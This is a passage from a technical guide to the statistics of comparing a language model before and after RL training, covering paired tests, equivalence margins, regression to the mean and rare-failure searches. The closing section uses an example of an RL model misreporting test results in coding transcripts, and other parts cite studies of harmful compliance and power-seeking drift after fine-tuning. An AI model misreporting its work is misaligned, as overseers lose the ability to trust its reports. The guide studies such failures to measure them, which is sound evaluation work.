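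The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the first row of the table, the rise of 4.8 points on these 500 prompts is exact, because rerunning them would give the same answers. The standard error of 1.82 points applies when the evaluator generalizes to similar prompts that were not tested. Neither figure includes the variation between repeated RL runs.

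### Prompts that come in families

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose each prompt independently. Suppose instead that the 500 prompts are 100 problems in five wordings each. If RL makes a model worse at a problem, it probably does so for several of the wordings, so the suite contains less information than 500 separate problems would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within families. For a paired comparison, ρ has to be the correlation between the per-prompt differences in the models' scores. If *m* is 5 and ρ is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.82 to 2.70 points. The 95% interval widens to −0.5 to 10.1 points and now includes zero, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than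 it seemed.

An evaluator can also calculate a clustered standard error directly. In Miller's paired version, *d*ᵢ is the difference on prompt *i* and *d̄* is the average difference. The evaluator adds up the deviations *d*ᵢ − *d̄* within each family, squares each family's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. If the deviations within a family have the same sign, their total is large and the standard error grows. On Anthropic models' scores, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

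Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems. One model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Pairing would remove some of the shared difficulty, so the effect on a before/after difference may be smaller than the effect on a single model's score.

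Clustered methods need a reasonable number of families. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates produced 95% intervals that covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On coding tasks from only two software repositories, coverage was 53%. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly, which restored coverage to about 93–98% on these concentrated test sets when each model's score was its average success rate. For a new suite, it is simpler to write more problems and fewer wordings of each.

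### Bootstrap and mixed-effects models

A paired bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. The evaluator draws 500 prompts from the suite at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all, and keeps both models' results for each drawn prompt together. The evaluator then recalculates the change and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these changes form the interval, which for the worked table would again be about 1.2 to 8.4 points. If prompts come in families, the evaluator draws whole families.

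*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this method to compare models before and after fine-tuning, with six paraphrases of each question. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, for which formulas exist. It is more useful for quantities such as the ratio of two failure rates.

A mixed-effects model handles several sources of variation at once. For yes/no outcomes, a suitable form is

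log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β × RL + *u*(prompt) + *v*(prompt) × RL,

where *p* is the probability of failure and RL is 1 for the RL model and 0 for the starting checkpoint. The term *u* allows some prompts to be harder than others, and *v* allows RL to affect them differently. The evaluator can add similar terms for families. The coefficient β measures the change in log-odds. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, the odds of failure on the 168 affected prompts rise from 1 (50%) to 1.8 (64%), the same ratio as 54 to 30.

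*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a simpler statistical model to compare language models' answers to yes/no questions about 200 papers. It let papers differ in difficulty but assumed the gap between any two language models was the same on every paper. With repeated runs before and after RL, that assumption would make the interval too narrow, because RL can help on some prompts and hurt on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes separate terms for how each language model responds to particular items and prompt wordings.

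According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, mixed-effects models give narrower intervals than simple averages in many cases but require more assumptions. Most before/after comparisons don't need them. They are most useful when the suite has families, several wordings and unequal numbers of runs. An evaluator who uses one should check the result against a paired bootstrap.

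### Testing many kinds of failure

If the evaluator tests 20 kinds of failure separately at the 5% level and RL changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Holm procedure limits this chance to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

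Suppose five categories have p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. The first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first two categories pass. With 20 categories, the first threshold would be 0.0025, so no category would pass if the smallest p-value were 0.009.

Pooling all the categories avoids the correction but can hide damage confined to one of them. For an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, Kübler and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.21 when they pooled six benchmarks. When they tested the most damaged benchmark and accounted for having picked the worst of six, the p-value was 0.014. The pooled test is better at finding damage spread over many categories, so the evaluator should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

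A category that stands out unexpectedly needs retesting with new prompts. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning left the overall score across seven dimensions unchanged but shifted two of them. He wrote new questions for those two and tested again. The share of responses that declined unnecessary power or resources had fallen by about 18 points on the original questions but fell by only 12 on the new ones, probably in part because of regression to the mean.

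### How many prompts to test

The required number of prompts depends on the smallest change worth detecting, δ, and on how often the models disagree. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, Miller's formula amounts to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/δ²,

where *V* is the variance of the paired differences. In the worked table *V* is about 0.166, so detecting a three-point rise would take roughly 1,450 prompts. Miller's own example, with a *V* of 1/9, needs 969. Reversing the formula shows that 500 prompts can reliably detect only changes of about 5.1 points (2.8 standard errors). The observed rise is slightly smaller, so if the true rise is 4.8 points, about one such test in four would miss it. Repeated runs lower *V* when much of it comes from noise. With five runs per prompt, the detectable change would fall to 2.4 points in the case where RL raised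 the rate on 168 prompts.

Kübler and colleagues recommend saving effort by dropping prompts whose results are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Dropping prompts this way is risky when attributing failures to RL. The evaluator should keep the prompts that the earlier model always passed, because introduced failures appear on those prompts.

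### Showing that a failure rate did not change

Finding no significant difference does not show that a failure was inherited. Suppose the evaluator had tested only 50 prompts, with nearly the same proportions as before: both models fail 6, only the starting checkpoint fails 3, only the RL model fails 5, and neither fails 36. McNemar's statistic is 4/8 = 0.5, and p is about 0.48. The failure rate still rose by four points, but the test set was too small for that rise to be statistically significant.

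To support that verdict, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) sets out the method for models that are supposed to perform alike. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter. If the margin is three points, the evaluator runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise of three points or more and one to rule out a fall that large. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

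For the 50 prompts, the 90% interval is −5.3 to 13.3 points, so the result is inconclusive. For the original 500, it is 1.8 to 7.8 points, which shows a rise but not whether the rise exceeds the margin.

Suppose the evaluator now tests a different kind of failure on 1,600 prompts. Both models fail 158, only the starting checkpoint fails 130, and only the RL model fails 138. The failure rate rises from 18.0% for the starting checkpoint to 18.5% for the RL model, a change of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.02 points. The 90% interval is −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the evaluator can report that the rate changed by less than three points. To call the failure "inherited", the evaluator strictly needs only the upper limit, since a large fall would mean that RL had partly repaired the failure.

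Equivalence tests need many prompts. Singh's planning formula gives about 1,150 for this margin and a disagreement rate of 16.8%, supposedly with an 80% chance of success if the true change is zero. The actual chance is only about 60%, because the interval has to clear both limits. An 80% chance takes

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.168/0.03², or about 1,600 prompts.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none used a numerical equivalence margin set in advance. Among 1,707 comparisons from public records, roughly 70% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

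Evaluators have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because almost any result is equivalent within some margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would satisfy, but describes these figures only as bounds on how large an effect could be. An evaluator who forgot to set a margin can likewise report that a rise above 2.2 points is unlikely.

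The margin should also depend on the failure rate. *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages but called them "practically equivalent" because they were well within a ten-point margin. By that standard, the RL model in the worked table would also be equivalent to its starting checkpoint, although it fails 27% more often. For a dangerous failure that occurs in 1% of responses, even a three-point margin would allow the rate to quadruple.

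An equivalence test compares only averages, so it can succeed even when individual answers have changed in opposite directions. In one of Singh's comparisons, accuracy was identical although 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% went from wrong to right. An evaluator can therefore call a category of failure inherited even though some prompts within it have become worse.

### Subtracting the change on control prompts

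A significant rise may come from something other than RL's effect on the failure under study. The new model might handle the test format worse, or the grader might score its style lower. The difference-in-differences method uses control prompts to estimate such general changes and subtracts them from the measured rise.

Suppose the evaluator also runs 500 control prompts, on which the failure rate rises from 4% to 6%. Only the starting checkpoint fails 8 of them, and only the RL model fails 18. The estimate is

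(22.8 − 18.0) − (6.0 − 4.0) = 2.8 points.

The combined standard error of the two changes is √(1.82² + 1.02²) = 2.09 points. The 95% interval, −1.3 to 6.9 points, includes zero, so the evaluator can no longer say that the failure under study rose more than failures in general.

The subtraction is valid only if the general problem would have raised both failure rates by the same number of points (the parallel-trends assumption). This is often doubtful. A tight token limit, for example, cuts off long mathematical solutions far more often than copied sentences. The result also depends on whether the increases are measured in points or in relative terms. The relative increase in failures was 27% on the main prompts but 50% on the controls. One check is to run the starting checkpoint under two test set-ups, such as two chat formats, and see whether the main and control failure rates shift equally.

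RL may also have damaged the skills that the controls test, in which case the subtraction removes part of RL's real effect. The evaluator should therefore report both the estimate of 2.8 points, which measures how much more RL affected one kind of failure than another, and the original 4.8 points, which measures the whole change.

A developer who can train extra models can use a control that requires weaker assumptions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful responses and matched controls on different responses to the same prompts, then subtracted each control's behavioural shift from that of its matched model. The average shift across 104 controls was close to zero (−0.023), but one control shifted by 0.275. Each fine-tuned model needs its own matched control because subtracting the average shift would have missed this large one.

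## What a before/after comparison shows about a single prompt

Developers often need to know whether RL made a model worse on a particular prompt, which a rise in the average failure rate does not show. The prompt might come from a user's complaint, with the RL model failing it and the starting checkpoint passing. An evaluator can find out whether the failure rate on that prompt rose by running both models on it enough times. However many runs there are, they cannot show whether the user would have seen the same failure without RL, but the two failure rates put bounds on that probability.

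### How many runs one prompt needs

When each model is run only once on a prompt, a pass followed by a failure is consistent with almost any pair of failure rates. In the earlier example, two identical models produced this result on 160 of the 1,000 prompts.

Even ten runs per model are often too few to show that two models fail at different rates. Suppose the starting checkpoint fails 2 of 10 runs and the RL model fails 7 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would split the nine failures at least this unevenly if both models were equally likely to fail. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 runs fail, 11,720 give one model seven or more failures, so the p-value is about 0.07.

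Even that figure assumes that the evaluator picked the prompt in advance. If the evaluator picked it because it stood out among 1,000 prompts, the Holm procedure starts with a threshold of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. With ten runs per model, only a change from no failures to ten, or the reverse, gives a p-value that small. With 50 runs per model, the same proportions as before (10 and 35 failures) give a p-value below one in a million.

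*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, with 50 runs per model. It counts a question as reliably worse if Fisher's test finds a significant change and the success rate falls by at least 20 points. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for the number of questions by limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged questions to 5%. It is less strict than Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of even one false alarm.

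Every upgrade brought both reliable gains and reliable losses on all three benchmarks. On hard olympiad mathematics, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the questions.

Xu and Wu then picked one run per model at random for each question, to see what a single-run test would have found. Across all the upgrades, 175 answers changed from right to wrong. In the full data, 87 of these cases were reliable regressions, 54 were inconclusive, 26 showed no change of practical size, and 8 were reliable improvements. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. Still, reliable regressions made up 50% of the cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, but only 7.5% of all cases, so such a change is a good reason to test a prompt again.

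Xu and Wu overstate their result when they place all 457 flagged questions above the noise floor. They shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and found that the 95th percentile of false flags was zero, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% guarantees roughly that result when no question has changed. When many questions have changed, the procedure allows about 5% of the flags to be false, which would be up to 23 of the 457.

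### Regression to the mean

Evaluators usually choose which prompts to examine based on their first results, which creates its own bias. Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on a large suite of prompts whose failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and keeps only the prompts that passed. On a second run, the same model will fail about a third of them, because some are prompts it usually fails but happened to pass the first time. If the second run instead came from an RL model with the same failure rates, the evaluator might conclude that RL had raised the failure rate on these prompts from 0% to 33%.

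This is regression to the mean, and it is larger when the correlation between measurements is lower. If two measurements have the same mean and spread and a correlation of *r*, a group that averages *d* away from the mean on one will average about *r* × *d* away on the other. In the example, the mean failure rate is 50%, so the selected prompts start 50 points below it. The correlation between two single runs is 1/3, so on the next run they will be about 17 points below the mean, at 33%. More runs raise the correlation. With ten runs it is 0.83, so prompts that passed all ten will fail about 8% of later runs.

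*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes how the same effect misled psychologists who study unconscious thought. In one experiment, researchers showed 42 people sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" in a way meant to keep the sums invisible, then measured whether people read the correct answer aloud faster. A separate test showed that many participants had noticed the sums. The researchers dropped 25 people, mostly for scoring above chance on that test, found that the rest still read the answer faster, and inferred that people can do arithmetic unconsciously.

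But the awareness test was noisy, so some of the remaining participants had probably noticed the sums and scored low by chance. As a group, they were 0.785 standard deviations below average on awareness. The correlation between awareness and the speed-up was only 0.198, so regression to the mean would put them just 0.155 standard deviations below average on the speed-up. We would therefore expect a nearly normal speed-up even if it depended entirely on awareness.

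The solution is to select prompts using one set of runs and measure failures on another, much as Shanks recommends two independent tests of awareness. Suppose the evaluator runs the starting checkpoint ten times on each prompt and selects the prompts that passed the first five runs. In the evenly spread suite, the checkpoint will fail about 14% of the second five runs on those prompts. A later model that behaves the same way will also fail about 14%, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. If the evaluator selected prompts for the largest apparent rise in failures, both models need fresh runs.

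Health researchers have the same difficulty when a programme enrols patients with unusually high costs or blood pressure, which tend to fall even without the programme. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at a control group or a period without a programme. The equivalent for a language model is an A/A comparison on only the selected prompts.

### The Reliable Change Index

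Clinical psychologists also need to judge single cases. If a patient's depression score falls after therapy, the fall may be no larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. To check, psychologists usually use the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which *Reliable and clinically significant change* traces to a 1984 paper by Jacobson, Follette and Revenstorf and a correction published two years later. The RCI is the change in a score divided by the standard error of that change, and a change counts as reliable if its RCI is beyond ±1.96.

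Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to language models, treating each question as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers from the older and newer versions,

RCI = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*,

where *S* = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and each version's SEM (standard error of measurement) is SD × √(1 − *r*). Here SD is the spread of scores across all the questions, and *r* is their reliability. To estimate *r*, Cacioli repeatedly split each question's ten answers into two random halves, correlated the halves, and adjusted the result to apply to all ten answers.

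Cacioli tested four models on 2,000 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. The study compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, so the results concern version updates and do not isolate the effect of RL. Cacioli excluded questions on which both versions scored at the bottom or top of the scale, which removed more than half of the questions for each pair.

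| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after (%) | 37.0 → 38.6 | 44.9 → 47.7 |
| Standard error of the change, *S* | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Questions left to analyse | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably worse | 270 | 254 |
| No reliable change | 361 | 92 |

The small gains in accuracy were the net result of hundreds of changes in opposite directions, many of them large. Among questions that changed reliably, the median shift was 50 points for Llama 3.1 and 90 for Qwen 3. Losses were greatest in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

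Cacioli compared the Llama results with a single answer per question at temperature 0. Of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. Of the 329 questions that changed in the single answers, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change by the index. In the abstract, Cacioli describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions, and Xu and Wu repeat the claim. But 25% is the share of flagged questions that the index classed as unchanged. The single answers flagged about 5% of all unchanged questions.

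### Where the index goes wrong

The standard error *S* is the same for every question in a pair, but the noise varies from none on a question the model always gets right to a great deal on one it gets right half the time. Llama 3 answered 1,430 of the 2,000 questions either always correctly or never correctly, and these questions lower the average error.

Since scores move in steps of one answer in ten, both values of *S* in the table set the threshold at a shift of two answers. If a question's true success rate is 50% in both versions, the standard error of the change is √(2 × 0.25/10), or 0.22, and chance alone produces a shift of two or more answers 50% of the time. This falls to 39% at a true success rate of 80% and 24% at 90%. For a question with a 50% success rate, the threshold should be five answers, because chance produces a shift at least that large about 4% of the time.

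Cacioli acknowledges that a single error term is a simplification but calls it conservative, because calculating *S* separately for each level of difficulty classified even more changes as reliable. This does not answer the objection, because questions of similar difficulty have similar scores, so their SD is small and the formula may understate the error even further.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how many changes noise could explain. *S*² is the average noise variance of a change, so multiplying it by 2,000 gives a total noise variance of about 14.4 for Llama and 6.0 for Qwen. With ten answers per version, an unchanged question's chance of crossing the threshold is at most about 13.5 times its noise variance. Noise should therefore account for no more than about 195 of the 591 changed Llama questions and 80 of the 560 changed Qwen questions. Cacioli's main finding, that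 many questions changed in both directions, still holds after this check, but the verdict on any one question of middling difficulty is unreliable.

The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The table implies 591 changed questions (321 + 270), or 62% of those analysed, but elsewhere the paper gives 426, or 45%. The most likely explanation is that the paper used two thresholds, with 591 questions shifting by at least two answers and 426 by at least three. The Qwen counts are consistent.

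Cacioli uses a permutation test to show that the changes exceed chance. The test seems to swap the version labels on all ten of a question's answers together. A swap turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size, so the number of changed questions stays the same and only their directions vary. The reported 95th percentiles, 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen, are almost exactly the 95th percentiles for the number of heads in 426 and 560 coin tosses.

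Such a test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that either count exceeds what noise would produce. It also cannot find both counts unusually high, since one rises only when the other falls. The paper reports that both Llama counts exceed the limit of 229, but the counts come from the set of 591 and the limit from the set of 426. The smaller set had about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the limit. To measure noise, the evaluator should pool the 20 answers to each question and split them at random into two groups of ten, as Xu and Wu did with their 100.

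Regression to the mean affects another result. Among Llama questions that started with a success rate of 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those that started at 80% or more, 105 got worse and none improved. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns against the same analysis in neuroscience, where researchers group neurons by their initial activity and then find that quiet ones became more active and active ones quieter. Cacioli recognises the effect and reasonably argues that it cannot explain why different subjects declined in the two families. But the exclusion rule makes the pattern stronger. A question that Llama 3 never got right stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once, so every such question had to improve.

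One way to fix the error term is to estimate it from cases where nothing changed. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) applies the RCI to people and estimates the measurement error from a control group. An evaluator could estimate it from an A/A comparison, but would still need a separate estimate for each level of difficulty.

### Learning from the other prompts

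Fisher's test avoids the problem of a shared error term, but it ignores everything the evaluator has learned from the rest of the suite. If most prompts rarely fail, seven failures in ten runs are probably partly bad luck. A beta-binomial model takes this into account. It describes the spread of failure rates across prompts with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). After *c* failures in *K* runs, the estimated failure rate for a prompt is

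(α + *c*) / (α + β + *K*).

Suppose the suite's failure rates average 10% and are modeled by a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. If a prompt fails two times in ten before fine-tuning and seven times in ten after, its estimated failure rates are 2.5/15, or 17%, and 7.5/15, or 50%. The apparent rise shrinks from 50 points to 33. This corrects for regression to the mean, but only as well as the beta distribution fits the real failure rates.

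*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with α and β fixed in advance. In a hierarchical model, the evaluator instead estimates them from the whole suite. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the result as partial pooling, a compromise between treating all prompts as alike and treating each as unrelated to the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a beta-binomial model fitted results from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, better than an ordinary binomial model.

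The statistical model should also allow for the possibility that RL left a prompt's failure rate unchanged. Suppose the rate either stayed the same or moved to an unrelated value, with all values equally likely. Two failures in ten runs before RL and seven in ten after are then 5.4 times as likely if the rate changed as if it did not. If RL changed one prompt in ten, these results raise the odds of a change from 1:9 to 5.4:9, a probability of about 37%. If RL changed half the prompts, the probability is 84%. The same 20 runs can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the share of prompts RL changed, which the evaluator can estimate from the full suite.

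Kher and colleagues also use these estimates to decide which prompt to run next, choosing the one whose result should reduce uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly to count the prompts above a chosen success rate. It helped little on a set of harmful requests that the model almost always refused. In a before/after comparison, an evaluator could use the same method to give extra runs of both models to prompts whose failure rates are still uncertain, and none to prompts that never fail.

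### Whether the failure would have happened anyway

Suppose the evaluator has run one prompt enough times to know its exact failure rates, 10% before RL and 30% after. A user shows the evaluator one failed response from the RL model. Would the starting checkpoint have failed too?

The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity (PN), which *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. Here, PN is the share of the RL model's failures that would have been passes if the starting checkpoint had answered instead.

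Imagine 100 occasions on which either model could have answered. The RL model would fail on 30 and the starting checkpoint on 10. At most 10 of the 30 failures can fall on occasions when the starting checkpoint would also have failed. RL is therefore responsible for at least 20 of the 30, or two thirds. It could be responsible for all 30, if the starting checkpoint's 10 failures all fall on occasions when the RL model would have passed. In general, with failure rates *p*₀ before RL and *p*₁ after it, the limits are

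max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁.

| Failure rate before → after (%) | Least share of later failures due to RL (%) | Greatest share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 → 30 | 67 | 100 |
| 20 → 30 | 33 | 100 |
| 30 → 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 → 90 | 22 | 33 |

If RL never prevents a failure that the starting checkpoint would have had, PN equals the lower limit exactly. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is usually doubtful for RL, which fixes some failures while causing others. Without it, the two failure rates can only narrow PN to the range between the limits. Even if the failure rate stays at 30%, the starting checkpoint might not have had the same failures.

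The lower limit exceeds one half whenever the failure rate more than doubles. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility, and that the test is a cautious version of "more probable than not".

The limits assume, among other things, that the failure rates are the true rates, but estimates from small samples can be badly wrong. If the starting checkpoint failed 20 of 200 runs and the RL model failed 60 of 200, the estimated lower limit is 67%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 79%. If they failed 1 of 10 and 3 of 10, the estimate is the same, but the interval includes zero.

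The choice of model must also be unrelated to anything else that affects failure, a condition Tian and Pearl call exogeneity. Running both models on the same prompt with the same settings meets this condition, but comparing complaints from before and after a release may not. Tian and Pearl show why this matters with an invented drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug caused at least 12.5% of deaths among those who took it. When people choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, the figures show that everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it, because the patients who were dying anyway had avoided it. Similarly, limits from a test may not apply to a failure reported by a user if the people who choose the new model ask different questions.

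Applying the limits to each prompt separately also helps. In an earlier example, RL lowered the failure rate from 20% to 0% on half the prompts and raised it from 20% to 40% on the rest. The average did not change, so the lower limit calculated from it is zero. But all the remaining failures come from the prompts that got worse, where the lower limit is 50%.

### Using the same random numbers for both models

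Asking what would have happened also assumes that each occasion has a definite answer. Tian and Pearl consider this assumption reasonable for patients, whose susceptibility to a drug stays fairly constant, but less reasonable when randomness is part of the process itself. When a language model samples a response, only the random numbers used to pick the tokens could be held constant.

Suppose a response is wrong if one particular token is wrong, and the probability that this token is wrong is 10% before RL and 30% after. There are several ways to turn random numbers into tokens with these probabilities.

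| How the models pick the token | Later failures that the starting checkpoint would have avoided (%) |
|---|---|
| Both use the same number between 0 and 1, and each is wrong if it is below its own failure rate | 67 |
| Each uses its own separate random number | 90 |
| Both use the same number, but the starting checkpoint is wrong below 0.1 and the RL model above 0.7 | 100 |

All of these give the same failure rates, so we can't tell them apart with any number of ordinary runs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) make the same point about whole responses in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. To get a definite answer, they specify a mechanism called Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are held fixed, the model keeps its original token unless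 another token has become more likely relative to it. For the single token in the table, this gives 67%.

One reason to choose this mechanism is that PyTorch, a common software library for running models, uses it to sample tokens by default. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, by Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), uses it to compare models. An evaluator can do the same by giving both models the same random seed, provided they share a vocabulary, as an RL model and its starting checkpoint normally do. If the evaluator did not save the random numbers behind a failure, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to draw numbers consistent with the observed response. The evaluator could then run the starting checkpoint with many such draws and count how often it passes.

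Running the models from before and after RL on the same prompt with the same random numbers shows whether the failure appears only after RL under one sampling mechanism, but it does not prove that RL caused the failure. The comparison also becomes less informative as responses get longer. Once the models pick different tokens, the same random numbers apply to different text, and the rest of the response is close to a fresh sample.

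Shared random numbers have a more practical use in reducing noise. In the single-token example, they cut the variance of the difference between the models' results from 0.30 to 0.16, so the evaluator needs only about half as many runs for the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report needing up to 75% fewer runs on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and they expect the method to work best on closely related models. The method does not change either model's failure rate.

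### What the results can and cannot support

The table applies these limits to a prompt that the evaluator chose before seeing any results.

| Failures before → after | What the evaluator can report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 → 1 of 1 | A reason to test the prompt again | Whether the failure rate changed |
| 2 of 10 → 7 of 10 | Weak evidence that the rate rose | Whether the rise was chance |
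| 10 of 50 → 35 of 50 | The rate rose, and the failure was amplified | Which of the later failures would have happened anyway |
| 0 of 50 → 35 of 50 | The rate rose from below about 6%, and the failure was introduced within that limit | Whether the earlier model fails more rarely, or with other wordings |
| 35 of 50 → 35 of 50 | The rate probably changed by less than about 15 points | Whether it changed by a smaller amount |

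An "inherited" verdict on one prompt therefore takes many runs. The evaluator would need about 450 runs of each model to narrow the 90% interval in the last row to five points either way. Testing for equivalence across a group of similar prompts usually takes less compute.

Counts of passes and failures also do not show what kind of failure occurred. To recognise an unmasked failure, the evaluator has to record how far each run got. A failure may also concern only the format of the answer. On an instruction-following benchmark, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under the strict grader, but only 0.04 points lower under one that tolerated small differences in format. Harmon and colleagues add that a model may still have the knowledge behind an answer it no longer gives, so even a reliable change from right to wrong does not prove that training erased that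 knowledge.

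## Searching the base model for the same failure

Suppose a prompt fails in 35 of 50 runs after RL and in none of 50 before it. RL may have introduced the failure, or it may have amplified one that was already there but too rare to show up in 50 runs. To find out, the evaluator has to search more thoroughly for the failure in the earlier model, which is usually the starting checkpoint and sometimes the base model. The simplest way is to sample more responses. The evaluator can also have the earlier model continue a transcript in which the RL model failed, or compare the probabilities the two models assign to the same text.

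### How many clean samples are enough

If *n* independent responses from the base model contain no failure, its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/*n*. For 300 responses the limit is 1%. That is good evidence of a change if the RL model fails 5% of the time, but it is useless if the RL model fails 0.3% of the time, because a model with that failure rate would produce no failures in 300 responses 41% of the time.

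| RL model's failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 earlier responses if the rate never changed | Clean responses needed to show that the earlier rate was under a tenth of this |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 5 million | 600 |
| 1% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.3% | 41% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 300,000 |

The last row requires a limit of 0.001%, which engineers call "five nines" reliability (99.999%). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that bounding such rare failures tightly takes a prohibitive number of runs.

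The limit covers only what the evaluator sampled. If the 300 responses come from 300 different prompts, it applies to the average failure rate over similar prompts, and the earlier model might still fail every time on a few of them. Getting the same limit for a single prompt takes 300 responses to that prompt. If a base model attempts the task in only 100 of its 300 responses, the limit on its failure rate when it attempts the task is 3%.

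Sampling settings can also hide a failure. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a test in which OLMo 2 1B was asked to say something harmful to parents planning a birthday party. The checkpoint before RLVR refused in all 50,000 runs, which puts its rate of compliance below 0.006%. The model after RLVR complied in about 1 run in 100, an increase of more than 160-fold. But the researchers sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, so a harmful reply that needed one of the least likely tokens could not have appeared in any number of runs. An evaluator should therefore also search with the settings used to generate responses during RL, since those settings determined which responses RL could reward.

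Suppose a longer search finds 2 failures in 3,000 responses from the starting checkpoint, and the RL model fails 5% of the time. The verdict becomes "amplified", by a factor of about 75, although with so few failures the true factor could be anywhere from 20 to 600. The failure was therefore present before RL, but even at a factor of 20, the bounds on the probability of necessity imply that at least 95% of the RL model's failures would not have happened with the starting checkpoint. The reward is still the first thing to check.

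### Continuing the RL model's transcript

Sampling from the start of a prompt is wasteful when the failure comes late in a long task. In the earlier coding example, the starting checkpoint reached the final report too rarely to compare the models there. But the evaluator can take the 180 transcripts in which the RL model reached the report, cut each one just before it, and have the starting checkpoint write the rest. The RL model misreported the test results in 72 of the 180. If the starting checkpoint also misreports in about 72, the two models behave alike at this step and the failure is probably unmasked. If it misreports in 9, RL changed how the model writes the report.

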